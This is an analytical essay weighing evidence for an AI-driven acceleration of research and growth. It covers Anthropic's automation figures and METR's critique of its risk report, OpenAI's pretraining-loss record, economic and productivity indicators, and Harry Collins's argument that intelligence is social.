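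Anthropic also grades how much of its AI research and development Claude does, on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, Claude completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person oversees it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that 26 percent of the work was at that level in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area. The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated from these figures that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, and that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year. His extrapolation assumes that the remaining work will shift to Claude as quickly as the first 26 percent did, but companies usually automate the easiest tasks first.

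### The dispute over the August risk report

Anthropic has promised to strengthen security and monitor its own AI development more closely by the time AI doubles the pace of its research. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a discussion of the company's policy, quotes the threshold as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. It had become less confident that it was still below the threshold, because its models were nearing the top scores on its most concrete tests, which no longer registered further improvement.

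METR separately reviewed the public version and a private version of that report, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This is a more serious criticism than METR made of Anthropic's previous risk report. In February, it found the evidence in that report inadequate and objected to a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It still agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, because other evidence showed that the model was not capable enough.

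Whether Anthropic has now crossed its own threshold depends on the baseline. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it has. If AI alone has raised the pace to 1.7 times that of 2024 and 2025, the company is a little short of a doubling. But its researchers were already using AI in those years, and the threshold refers to the pace without it. If AI had already made them 1.2 times as fast then, the pace is now about 2.1 times what it would be without AI. The uncertainty in METR's estimates is much larger than the gap between these two figures, so the data don't show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

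Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its safety policy, replied to METR on the day of publication. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints his statement. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He took the assessment to mean that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model, but that development could accelerate further by default. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them because, he said, the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster.

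The second reason is plausible, since anyone who knew which uses of AI had worked best could copy them. But it doesn't explain why Anthropic could not publish coarser figures, such as the growth of its staff and experiments. McCandlish promised a report within weeks on the company's own analysis of its pace and where it stands relative to the threshold. Stock market rules complicate such disclosures. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic is in a quiet period after its share sale until 14 December, and that investors could ask why any new figure was missing from its prospectus.

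### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI has published a different kind of evidence. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text it has not seen, so a lower number means better predictions. The text here is OpenAI's own code. Each loss corresponds to an average probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the usual convention, the figures are:

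| Model | Loss | Average probability given to the correct next piece |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37 percent |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40 percent |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base, on the same text | 0.819 | 44 percent |
| OpenAI model that began solving major open problems in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47 percent |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51 percent |

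The average in the right-hand column is a geometric mean. Small changes in this average can accompany large changes in what a model can do, and nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which loss.

OpenAI's record shows a steep acceleration in 2026, though one might have expected a slowdown. No model can predict text perfectly, so loss has a floor above zero, and progress should become harder as models approach it. For example, if the floor were 0.6, reducing loss from 1.00 to 0.96 would remove a tenth of the avoidable loss, while reducing it from 0.80 to 0.76 would remove a fifth.

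The acceleration looks steep partly because the earlier period was slow. Mowshowitz points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved enormously in those years, but mostly through later stages of training and through reasoning step by step before answering, which doesn't lower the loss. A company that refocused on pretraining would show a sharp acceleration on this measure even if its overall rate of progress had stayed the same.

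OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if the company did not correct for this, the newer models would look worse relative to GPT-4 than they were. That would exaggerate both the slow period and the acceleration, but it would not affect the fall in loss during 2026. Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artifact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text. Mowshowitz doubts that an artifact explains the shape.

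OpenAI's explanation differs from METR's. It attributes most of its acceleration in 2026 to long-term research and to investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation, though AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models. Both accounts may be right, since they concern different companies and METR's index covers all of training, not just pretraining. But OpenAI's record shows that a lab can accelerate sharply for reasons that have little to do with AI doing the research.

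Pachocki nevertheless thinks that AI could start producing many pretraining advances as soon as 2027. He bases this on mathematics, where OpenAI's models made little progress on open problems for more than a year until a better base model began solving one after another. He concedes that AI research relies more on experiments than mathematics does. A model can check a proof without any new chips, but finding out whether a training method works at full scale requires running it on many chips.

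### What one year can't settle

A doubled pace over one year is a large change. If AI caused most of it, the feedback that Good described has begun in a weak form, with people still in the loop. But the pace could now fall back, stay where it is or keep rising, and all of these are consistent with METR's data. In the table below, one unit is the progress that Anthropic used to make in a year:

| Time since October 2025 | Pace falls back after one year | Pace stays doubled | Pace itself doubles every year |
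|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 1 year | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 18 months | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| 2 years | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 3 years | 4.0 | 6.0 | 14.0 |

The totals are identical after one year. The right-hand column differs slightly at six months, but the difference is too small to detect with only a handful of models whose scores are uncertain.

A temporary rise could come from a method that companies take a year or two to exploit, such as the growing use of reinforcement learning, which may explain the faster trend in time horizons. According to *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, if that source of growth ran out soon, it would have moved the long-term trend forward by less than a year in total.

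The middle column shows steady exponential growth at a faster rate than before. Each doubling of efficiency adds roughly the same number of points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a straight line on the index means exponential growth in efficiency, and a steeper straight line means a shorter doubling time. AI could produce this outcome by giving research a single large boost that later models don't increase.

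A similar acceleration began 18 months earlier. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on Epoch AI's index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared. AI was contributing little to research at the time, so the pace of progress can nearly double without AI improving itself. Progress also continued at the faster rate, which counts against assuming that every acceleration is temporary.

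The right-hand column shows how a self-reinforcing process might look, with each improvement making the next one come sooner. The pace doubles at regular intervals, so even this is not a singularity in the mathematical sense, but three years of such growth would bring as much progress as Anthropic used to make in 14 years.

### Observations that would tell the cases apart

The simplest test is to repeat METR's assessment. Anthropic's pace in the year to October 2027 would be one, two or four times the old pace, depending on the column. If the new measurement had the same proportional margin of error as the last one, the three intervals would not overlap. A measurement in April would be less decisive, because it would cover half as much time and fewer models.

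A faster pace would not by itself show that AI was the cause. Anthropic would also have to disclose how quickly its staff and its compute for experiments had grown, because a company can keep accelerating by spending more. For progress to reinforce itself, AI's contribution has to rise with each generation of models by enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. A company could measure that contribution by giving a new model to a randomly chosen half of its teams a month early, then comparing what the two groups achieved instead of asking how productive they felt. Some teams would object, as METR's programmers did, and one month may be too short for research to show results.

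The acceleration may not extend to tasks that companies don't train for. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures of progress and found no acceleration on one, WeirdML, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not aimed their recent training at such conditions. If scores like these stay on their old trend while Anthropic's index keeps rising faster, the company is getting better at producing certain skills, but not necessarily at research in general. A similar acceleration on messy work, such as the internal tasks on which Naam bases his criticism of the benchmarks, would be stronger evidence that the acceleration is general.

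Comparable figures from Google and OpenAI would show whether Anthropic is a special case. OpenAI's loss record can't be compared directly with Anthropic's index, but Microsoft has tested one of its own models on OpenAI's text, so companies can use the same test when they want to.

Finally, the time between generations should shrink if each model speeds up work on the next. Anthropic finished training Models 2, 3 and 4 within about four months, but these dates alone don't show whether each model helped build its successor or the company developed them in parallel.

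## Evidence from the economy and from scientific output

Clark told the IMF meeting that AI would speed up science as a whole, not just AI research. If he is right, the effects should eventually appear outside the AI companies, in output, productivity, investment and useful discoveries. Economists had worked out what to look for well before the 2026 announcements.

### What a Singularity would look like in the statistics

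Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, set the threshold for a singularity at growth of 20 percent a year, which would double the economy in less than four years. He pointed out that fast computers do not guarantee such growth, because consumers "cannot eat the electronic output" and production also needs labor, energy and materials. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between information and everything else.

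Suppose people spend half their money on information, whose productivity grows by 20 percent a year, and half on handicrafts, whose productivity never changes. The economy grows at first by about 10 percent a year. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, is 0.5, the share of money spent on information shrinks as it gets cheaper, and growth falls to about 5 percent after ten years. If σ is 1.5, that share grows, and growth rises to about 14 percent over the same period.

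Nordhaus derived seven tests from this reasoning and applied them to US data. Two were positive. Capital was taking a rising share of national income, and computers, software and other information capital made up a rising share of the capital stock. The other five were negative. For example, productivity and wages were not growing faster than before. In his model, growth passes 20 percent a year when capital's share of income reaches about 80 percent. At the recent rate of increase, the share would reach that level around 2100.

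The date is the weakest part of his analysis, because extending a straight line from the early part of an accelerating process always gives a date that is too late. The tests are more useful as a list of things to watch.

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, modeled two million years of estimated world output as three eras of steady growth: hunting, farming and industry. Each era grew about a hundred times faster than the one before and multiplied output by a few hundred. The world economy now doubles roughly every 20 years, and another hundredfold speedup would make it double about every ten weeks. If the industrial era also multiplies output by a few hundred, it would last about eight doublings, or 160 years at the present pace, so a new era could begin this century.

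Hanson's pattern rests on only two transitions, and nobody measured output in the Stone Age. In the online discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, a contributor who had modeled similar data conceded that such data are very bad. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also reports that growth over the last half-century has fallen far behind the long-run trend. Still, the growth rate has jumped before, so a century of steady growth does not rule out another jump.

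### Where the figures stand

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now keeps an updated version of Nordhaus's list. As of July 2026, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* rated 12 US indicators by how strongly they point to explosive growth:

| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of business assets |
| Mild evidence | Real interest rates; information equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; electricity generation |
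| Neutral | Growth in output, in labor productivity, in total factor productivity and in energy use; two measures of how much of a product's price ultimately goes to capital |
| Contradictory evidence | None |

The lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation". Even the two strong ratings are weaker than they sound, because the lab compares each indicator with its level in 2010, so a series that has simply kept rising can earn a high rating. Both indicators with strong ratings continue trends that began long before large language models. The share of information equipment has only returned to its level in the early 2000s, after the dot-com boom.

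Productivity has improved since then, but not dramatically. US output per hour rose by 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. At that rate, output per hour would double in 33 years. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports an annual rate of 3.6 percent for the latest quarter alone, but single quarters are erratic, and the bureau had just revised the previous quarter's figure from 1.4 to 2.1 percent. Since late 2019, productivity has grown by 2.2 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019.

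AI may not be the reason productivity has improved. Philip Luck, an economist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues in *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* that companies kept too many workers during the pandemic and have since let the surplus shrink. Output has grown at about its old pace, while hours worked have grown much more slowly. In the internet boom of the late 1990s, by contrast, output growth rose from about 3 percent a year to 5 percent. Luck also tested six measures of how exposed each industry is to AI. None predicted where productivity had accelerated or where hours had been held down, but the number of surplus workers an industry had kept did predict the effect on hours.

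This is good evidence that AI did not start the improvement. It is weaker evidence about 2026, because the detailed industry data end in 2024, before companies had agents that could do hours of work unaided.

Labor's share of output fell to 53.0 percent in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. That decline counts as evidence for a Singularity on Nordhaus's list. But the official figure includes import duties in business output, although neither workers nor owners receive that money, so the recent sharp increase in US duties lowers labor's measured share. After removing such taxes from data that run to early 2026, Haver Analytics concluded that the decline many people expect from AI "hasn't happened yet".

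### Gordon's objection and the reply that data lag

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, objects that growth data show no sign of a Singularity. He argues that great inventions such as electricity and the combustion engine changed life more than computers have, and that a shortage of comparable inventions may slow growth in rich countries. An essay from the Center for Jobs likewise argues that the fast growth of the twentieth century, rather than the slower growth since, was the anomaly.

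Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find that productivity rises by roughly constant amounts, not by constant percentages. If an index of productivity starts at 100 and gains 1.5 points a year, its growth rate falls from 1.5 percent to 1 percent after 33 years. On this view, even ordinary exponential growth is too optimistic a description of the past. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil himself called the slow growth of productivity since the 1990s one of the great economic mysteries of the past decade (quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*).

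The usual reply is that companies need years to reorganize around a new technology, and productivity can stagnate in the meantime. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, told Fortune (2026) in February that the United States was moving from this investment phase into a "harvest phase". He estimated productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7 percent, but wanted several more periods of sustained growth before calling it a trend. The official figure for the latest year is 2.1 percent, which doesn't yet meet that condition.

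Simple arithmetic supports the idea of a lag. According to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, workers used generative AI in 4.1 percent of working hours in late 2024 and 5.7 percent in mid-2025. If AI made those hours 30 percent more productive, the increase in use would have added only about half a percent to national output. An effect that small is hard to distinguish from the effects of changes in hiring. So although Gordon is right about the data, they would have looked much the same even if AI were as useful as its enthusiasts believe.

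The lag should affect interest rates less because they depend on what people expect. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today, so they will lend only at a higher rate. Real interest rates are high by recent standards but still within their historical range, according to the Stanford lab. Government borrowing could also explain the rise. Investors therefore either do not expect explosive growth soon or do not expect to share in it.

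Economic output is also poor evidence of whether the earliest stage of Good's feedback loop has begun. A few thousand researchers could double the pace of AI research without visibly affecting the output of a country with more than 150 million workers.

### More code, more companies, more papers

Studies of programmers offer more direct evidence of AI's effects, since programmers have adopted it faster than almost anyone. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Merged code changes per developer did double, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

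Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Maggie Yang measured several stages of software production. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match.

Both results can be right, because merging changes is only part of producing a release. Someone still has to decide what to build, test the whole program and get it to customers. If coding takes 36 percent of the time needed for a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast, releases come out 1.3 times as fast, which matches the second study's finding. The absence of reversals also doesn't show that the changes were useful, since a firm reverses a change that breaks something but has no reason to reverse one that nobody needed. Developers ordered to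 double their output may also split their work into smaller changes.

Download counts have the opposite weakness, because they miss programs that people write for their own use, which AI has made much easier to write. But they suggest that public demand for new software grows more slowly than the supply.

Stripe based its claim about the Singularity on the rate at which people start companies. Kahn reports that incorporations through Atlas, Stripe's service for setting up companies in Delaware, have more than doubled since January. Sign-ups to Stripe rose by 50 percent, the largest jump in its history, and the median new customer earns 50 percent more than new customers did at the same stage a year earlier.

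Part of the surge comes from Stripe's growing market share. *Atlas Year* (Collison, 2025) reports that Atlas handled more than 20 percent of new Delaware C corporations, the usual form for a start-up. By August 2026, Stripe put its share of all Delaware incorporations at over a quarter. The two figures aren't quite comparable, but if Atlas doubled its business while its share rose from 20 to 25 percent, total incorporations rose by only 60 percent. Stripe also attracts unusually innovative companies, as it acknowledges in its letter. MBI Deep Dives' *Stripe’s “Singularity” and the Divergence from Adyen* (2026) notes that Stripe's revenue grew by 41 percent in the first half of the year, while that of its rival Adyen, which depends less on AI start-ups, grew by 21 percent.

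National figures are even more modest. Kahn cites an analysis of Census Bureau data that found 20 percent more one-person firms since 2025 and almost no change in the formation of larger ones. AI probably makes it easier to run a business alone, but an employee who leaves to do the same work as a one-person company adds a firm to the statistics without adding to output. The higher revenue of Stripe's new customers is better evidence, because people chose to pay them.

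Counts of scientific papers have a similar problem. Monthly submissions to arXiv, the server where researchers in mathematics, physics and computer science post new papers, roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. The server's announcement *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026) complained of more "thin papers of narrow scope" and limited each submitter to two submissions a month. Times Higher Education reported that submissions nevertheless reached a record 42,152 in October.

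Doubling the number of papers does not double knowledge, especially if the number of people who can read and check them stays the same. But AI systems also helped prove the local smoothing conjecture in October and the Riemann hypothesis in November, and each proof adds only a paper or two to the count. The count therefore misses the best evidence for Clark's claim and overstates the rest. A fairer measure would be the number of problems solved each year that specialists had already listed as important. That number has clearly jumped in mathematics, though Kahn reports that people may need months or years to work through the proofs OpenAI has published.

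AI has achieved less in other sciences so far. In his lecture, Clark pointed to viruses that researchers designed with AI, laboratory equipment that AI systems operate remotely, and drugs in clinical trials that AI largely designed. These are real advances in the early stages of research. But a drug counts as a success only once it has worked in patients, and designing the molecule faster does not shorten a trial that follows patients for two years.

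### The $44 trillion scenario

In Bangkok, Clark also cited a scenario in which the US economy reaches about $44 trillion by 2030, as Asianet Newsable (2026) reported. It comes from Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper published by Anthropic. One of its authors is Charles Jones, whose equation underlies most growth models of AI research. They worked out three futures and gave no probabilities for any of them:

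| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 4 percent | 12 percent | 30 percent |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35 percent | 57 percent | about 120 percent |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50 percent | 75 percent | 90 percent |
| GDP at 2025 prices | $34.1 trillion | $36.3 trillion | $44.4 trillion |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4 percent | 5.4 percent | 15.4 percent |
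| Unemployment | 3.9 percent | 4.6 percent | 11.9 percent |
| Workers' share of income | 59 percent | 56 percent | 45 percent |

Without AI, the same model gives a GDP of about $33.5 trillion, so AI adds roughly $11 trillion in the extreme case. A gain that large requires very fast adoption. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could handle 14 percent of tasks and that people used it for a tenth of those, or 1.4 percent of all tasks. For the share of tasks done with AI to reach 30 percent by 2030, it would have to double every nine or ten months. The scenario also assumes that AI creates no new kinds of work for people, and that investors can quickly expand the capital stock to 56 percent above what it would otherwise be. If the supply of capital responds only a third as strongly to higher returns, the gain in GDP falls from 32 percent to 21 percent.

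Clark told his audience to expect faster science, but in this model almost all the extra output comes from machines taking over existing office work. The stock of ideas ends up only 0.6 percent larger than without AI, because physical tasks still slow research. The paper therefore doesn't support the mechanism Clark described, but it doesn't refute it either, since the model leaves out some of the ways research and automation could reinforce each other and, by design, cannot produce a singularity. Korinek and colleagues think their estimate of the effect on innovation is probably a lower bound. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* adds that the extreme scenario would probably require recursively self-improving AI, so that scenario's growth figure depends on a development the model doesn't explain.

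Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out that the model also ignores whether anyone could afford to buy the extra output. With almost 12 percent of workers unemployed, spending might fall and reduce production. Some of the economists who reviewed a draft thought the extreme case was better read as a thought experiment, though more than one thought the paper underestimated how much AI could speed up technology. Clark used to expect much slower growth, predicting 3 to 5 percent a year in Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact*.

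Even growth of 15.4 percent would fall short of Nordhaus's threshold. Because the three scenarios hardly diverge before 2028, today's statistics are compatible with all of them. Anton Korinek told Axios that the next year or two will show how quickly AI improves and spreads. If productivity is still growing by about 2 percent a year in 2029, the extreme scenario will have been wrong, and a lag will no longer explain the slow growth.

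### Adoption at the speed of institutions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would not expect the extreme scenario. In their essay "AI as Normal Technology", they argue that powerful technologies spread slowly because organizations have to change their procedures, rules and equipment to use them. For example, parts of air traffic control still run on mid-20th-century technology, although better technology has existed for decades. They also doubt that recursive self-improvement will lead to superintelligence, because some obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI are outside the AI system and can't be removed by improving its design.

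Henry Farrell, a political scientist, agrees about the pace but objects to the word "normal". *Understanding AI as a social technology*, from his newsletter Programmable Mutter, takes up the statistician Cosma Shalizi's suggestion that the Singularity has already happened and that we call it the Industrial Revolution. Farrell thinks it is still going on, with mechanization, electricity, computers and now AI as stages of one "Slow Singularity". In his view, each stage has taken decades because people fight over who gains and who loses. This fits Hanson's picture of the industrial era, but Farrell uses "Singularity" to mean accelerating change over two centuries, which is compatible with nothing unusual happening by 2030.

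Institutions sometimes change quickly. The firm that He and colleagues studied ordered its developers to double their output, and they did. New companies can also start with AI instead of converting to it, and may take customers from older ones that are slow to change. An AI agent that uses the same software and takes the same instructions as an office worker requires less reorganization than an electric motor did in a factory built around steam. But survey results conflict on whether AI use is still spreading. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* cites one survey in which use at work fell and two in which it rose towards half of workers.

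Slow adoption is a convincing reason to doubt that national growth will reach 20 percent within a few years. It is less convincing as an objection to Good's loop, because the loop requires only a handful of AI companies to adopt AI, and they are the most eager adopters in the world. Slow adoption by hospitals and air traffic controllers doesn't directly delay the next model, but it could do so indirectly, since AI companies need customers to pay for ever larger data centers.

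### Electricity and equipment

In its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026, the International Energy Agency (IEA) projects that data centers worldwide will use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030 under governments' stated policies, about twice the 485 they used in 2025. AI facilities account for roughly three quarters of the increase. Asianet's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* reports that delays in connecting to the grid and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment are holding construction back. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, developers have planned far more data centers than the grids can now supply, and they will not build all of them.

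A doubling in five years is fast for the electricity industry but slow compared with the recent growth of AI compute. Suppose AI facilities used 100 of the 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. On the agency's projection, they would use nearly five times as much in 2030. If the computation chips do per unit of electricity also doubled every two years, total AI compute would grow about 27-fold. At the recent rate of 3.3-fold a year, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, it would grow almost 400-fold. So either compute will grow much more slowly by the end of the decade, or chip efficiency will have to improve much faster than assumed here, or the agency's projection is too low.

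Slower growth in compute would hurt AI progress by limiting both the size of training runs and the number of experiments. It would not by itself prevent a software-only explosion, but companies would then have to divide their chips between their own research and office work for customers. A shortage of power could therefore hold back the economic boom even while AI research accelerated.

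## Harry Collins's argument that intelligence comes from society

Harry Collins argues that intelligence belongs to societies, and that each person acquires it by growing up in one. He points out that children who grow up without human company don't develop normal human abilities, although their brains are human. He disagrees with most people who forecast a Singularity, who assume that a machine can become intelligent by itself, given enough computing power and good enough methods.

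In *Artifictional Intelligence*, Collins (2018) applied this idea to deep learning, the technique of training large networks of artificial neurons that underlies most recent AI. The website Conversational Leadership reproduces the book's two main theses. The first is that a computer can have full human-like intelligence, including fluency in a human language, only if it becomes fully part of ordinary human society. The second is that gradual improvement of current techniques won't make any computer fully part of that society. Baum (2020), reviewing the book in *Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, stresses that for Collins the machine has to take part in a society, not just observe it and process data about it.

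If both theses are true, gradual improvement won't produce human-like intelligence, though some new technique still might. The children are good evidence that human brains need company, but weaker evidence about machines, which may not depend on the same things. Both theses also concern human-like intelligence, whereas Good's argument requires only a machine that is better than people at designing machines.

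### Knowledge that a group holds

Collins developed his ideas by watching physicists at work. He has spent 45 years among the scientists who search for gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space and time, and he followed their first detection in 2015 as an insider. He was especially interested in tacit knowledge, know-how that people have but haven't written down.

Some tacit knowledge is eventually written down. Many of the scientists who first tried to build a TEA laser, a type of gas laser, worked from circuit diagrams. They put a heavy component on the bench, and the laser didn't work. People who had spent time with a group that owned a working laser mounted the component upside down in a frame, just above the electrode. This kept the connecting wire short enough for the laser to work, but they could copy the arrangement without knowing why it mattered. Physicists later worked out the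 reason and wrote it down. Collins calls this kind of knowledge relational tacit knowledge, and once it is in print, a machine can learn it as easily as a person can.

Collective tacit knowledge is Collins's term for know-how that a community holds and that newcomers learn only through socialisation, or taking part in the life of the group. It is harder to write down because it consists of judgments that the community keeps adjusting. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) illustrates it with an earlier study in which Collins sent a few gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard way of detecting the waves. The paper's author was a physics professor, and one of the physicists praised the writing and the equations, but the physicists still recognized it as fringe science and decided not to study it.

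They explained that they had never heard of the author or the journal, that the journal's authors mostly cited one another, and that the paper read like a typical attack on relativity. Collins added that their training had taught them what to pay attention to.

Several of these reasons look less tacit than Collins suggests, since a computer can look up an author's record or count how often a journal's authors cite one another. Collins and Thorne reply that nobody knows where to set the limit, and they admit that their own paper, which cites Collins often, might fail such a test. They also argue that a filter based on what most physicists write would reject every radical idea. The physicists knew of this danger, and one mentioned the risk of "missing an unknown Einstein". Their argument is a good one against a fixed rule, but it doesn't show that a system trained on many thousands of such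 decisions could not learn to make them. Collins and Thorne concede that language models might "stumble on" similar criteria in written sources.

### Salutes and greetings

With the philosopher Martin Kusch, Collins divided human actions into two kinds. Anybody can reproduce a mimeomorphic action, such as a military salute, by repeating the same movements. A polimorphic action, such as a greeting, has to change with the social situation. Someone who greeted a close friend, a judge and a grieving neighbor with the same words and gestures would seem to be joking, hostile, mad or foreign.

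Collins expects machines to do well at mimeomorphic actions and at anything else with fixed rules. Chess and Go have such rules, so the success of AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that taught itself to beat everyone at both games, doesn't count against his argument. But AlphaZero had no information about the pandemic, which a person sitting down to play in April 2020 would probably have mentioned before making a move.

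Some science is also close to following fixed rules. Collins and Thorne use the term "hypernormal science" for fields, such as molecular biology, whose members agree so completely on methods and assumptions that progress means solving large numbers of set puzzles. They see no reason why machines could not do valuable research in such fields, and they accept that the number of these fields may be growing. Collins's theory therefore predicts that machines will struggle where scientists still have to persuade each other about what counts as a good result, not that they will fail at research in general.

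It is hard to know in advance which fields those are. If people call a field hypernormal only after machines have succeeded in it, no success could count against the theory. But Collins and Thorne offer an independent sign, which is whether researchers at the frontier still disagree about procedures and assumptions.

### Fluency without practice

A person can learn to talk like an expert without being able to do the expert's work. Collins calls this interactional expertise, and he is an example himself. He is not a physicist and has never built a gravitational-wave detector, but he has twice passed an imitation game, a version of the Turing test played between people. Physicists could not tell his answers from those of a gravitational-wave physicist. *Expertise revisited I* (2016), by Collins and his colleague Robert Evans, traces the idea partly to a series of research projects on physics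 and scientific discovery.

Collins concludes from this that language contains an understanding of practical skills, though not the ability to perform them. He therefore accepts fluent conversation as proof of intelligence if the questions are hard enough and depend on social context. Collins is more generous to machines than many critics of AI, since a computer with no hands or laboratory could pass his test.

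Collins's own command of the language of physics also creates a problem for his argument, because if a sociologist can master that language without doing physics, a language model might do the same. Collins answers that he learned by talking with physicists for decades, whereas a model only reads. He adds that even he lacks the general training in physics that comes before the specialty. According to the Norwegian periodical Ny Tid, he admits that he can't always tell whether a controversial claim in the field is an elaborate joke, an ingenious idea or a deep misunderstanding, and he thinks a computer might acquire the kind of familiarity he has.

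This concedes a lot, because few people could pass as a gravitational-wave physicist. A machine that matched Collins would fall short of the best scientists but still understand far more physics than most people.

### Six levels of artificial intelligence

People constantly make up for each other's mistakes. When someone mumbles, the listener can usually work out the meaning from the situation. Collins calls this "repair" and argues that people also do it for machines without noticing. For example, a man who is 69 inches tall multiplies 69 by 2.54 on a calculator to get his height in centimeters. The calculator displays 175.26, but he tells people he is 175 centimeters tall, because he knows that height changes with every breath and is never stable to a tenth of a millimeter. He has repaired the calculator's answer by rounding it, yet he credits the calculator with being better at arithmetic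 than he is.

Collins (2021), in *The science of artificial intelligence and its critics*, uses repair to draw the most important line in a scale that first appeared in the 2018 book:

| Level | Collins's name | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| I | Engineered intelligence | Devices that control things, from washing machines to power stations |
| II | Asymmetrical prostheses | Machines that do a job people once did, while people repair their output (calculators, Siri) |
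| III | Symmetrical culture-consumers | Machines that repair what people say as well as people repair what machines say |
| IV | Humanity-challenging culture-consumers | The same ability, achieved by broadly the same process as in humans |
| V | Autonomous human-like society | Groups of machines that develop human-like cultures by themselves |
| VI | Autonomous alien society | Groups of machines with a kind of intelligence unlike ours |

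In 2021 Collins placed AI at the top of Level II and called the step to Level III huge. A machine at Level III could absorb the culture of any group it talked with. He did not rule this out. He wrote that some people who understood the difficulty expected it soon, and that he would be delighted to see it in his lifetime.

The scale measures how well machines fit into human society, not how capable or dangerous they are. Collins makes this point about Level I, where a faulty system in charge of missiles could destroy humanity without much intelligence of any kind. Similarly, a system that could design better chips than any engineer would still count as Level II if people had to repair its conversation, though Good would have regarded it as the start of an intelligence explosion.

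### Kurzweil's brain with one more layer

Kurzweil describes the brain as a hierarchy of pattern recognizers. Those at the bottom respond to simple features such as lines, those above them to shapes made of lines, and those near the top to whole objects and ideas. Signals also travel downward, so people's expectations affect what they see. Critics say that recognizing patterns isn't real understanding, and Kurzweil replies that by that standard people don't understand anything either.

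In an interview for the BCS, the British professional body for computing, Collins told Justin Richards that people who know about brains consider this model far too simple, but that he was willing to accept it for the sake of argument. He then added a top layer, made of the pattern recognizers in the brains of everyone else in a person's social groups. To see a piece of wood as a cricket bat, a person needs the idea of a cricket bat, which comes from living among people who know about cricket. Someone from a society without cricket can see the wood just as clearly but won't see it as a bat. Collins told Richards that his whole book comes down to the difference between these two pictures of the brain.

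The extra layer explains where concepts come from, which Kurzweil's hardware forecasts leave out. A computer as powerful as a brain, or as ten billion brains, would have no concept of a cricket bat until it got that concept from somewhere. But other people's brains affect us only through what we see and hear, above all through language, so Kurzweil could accept the new layer and describe it as training data. A language model learns from the writing of an enormous number of people, many of whom have written about cricket. The disagreement would then be about how much of a society's knowledge gets into its writing.

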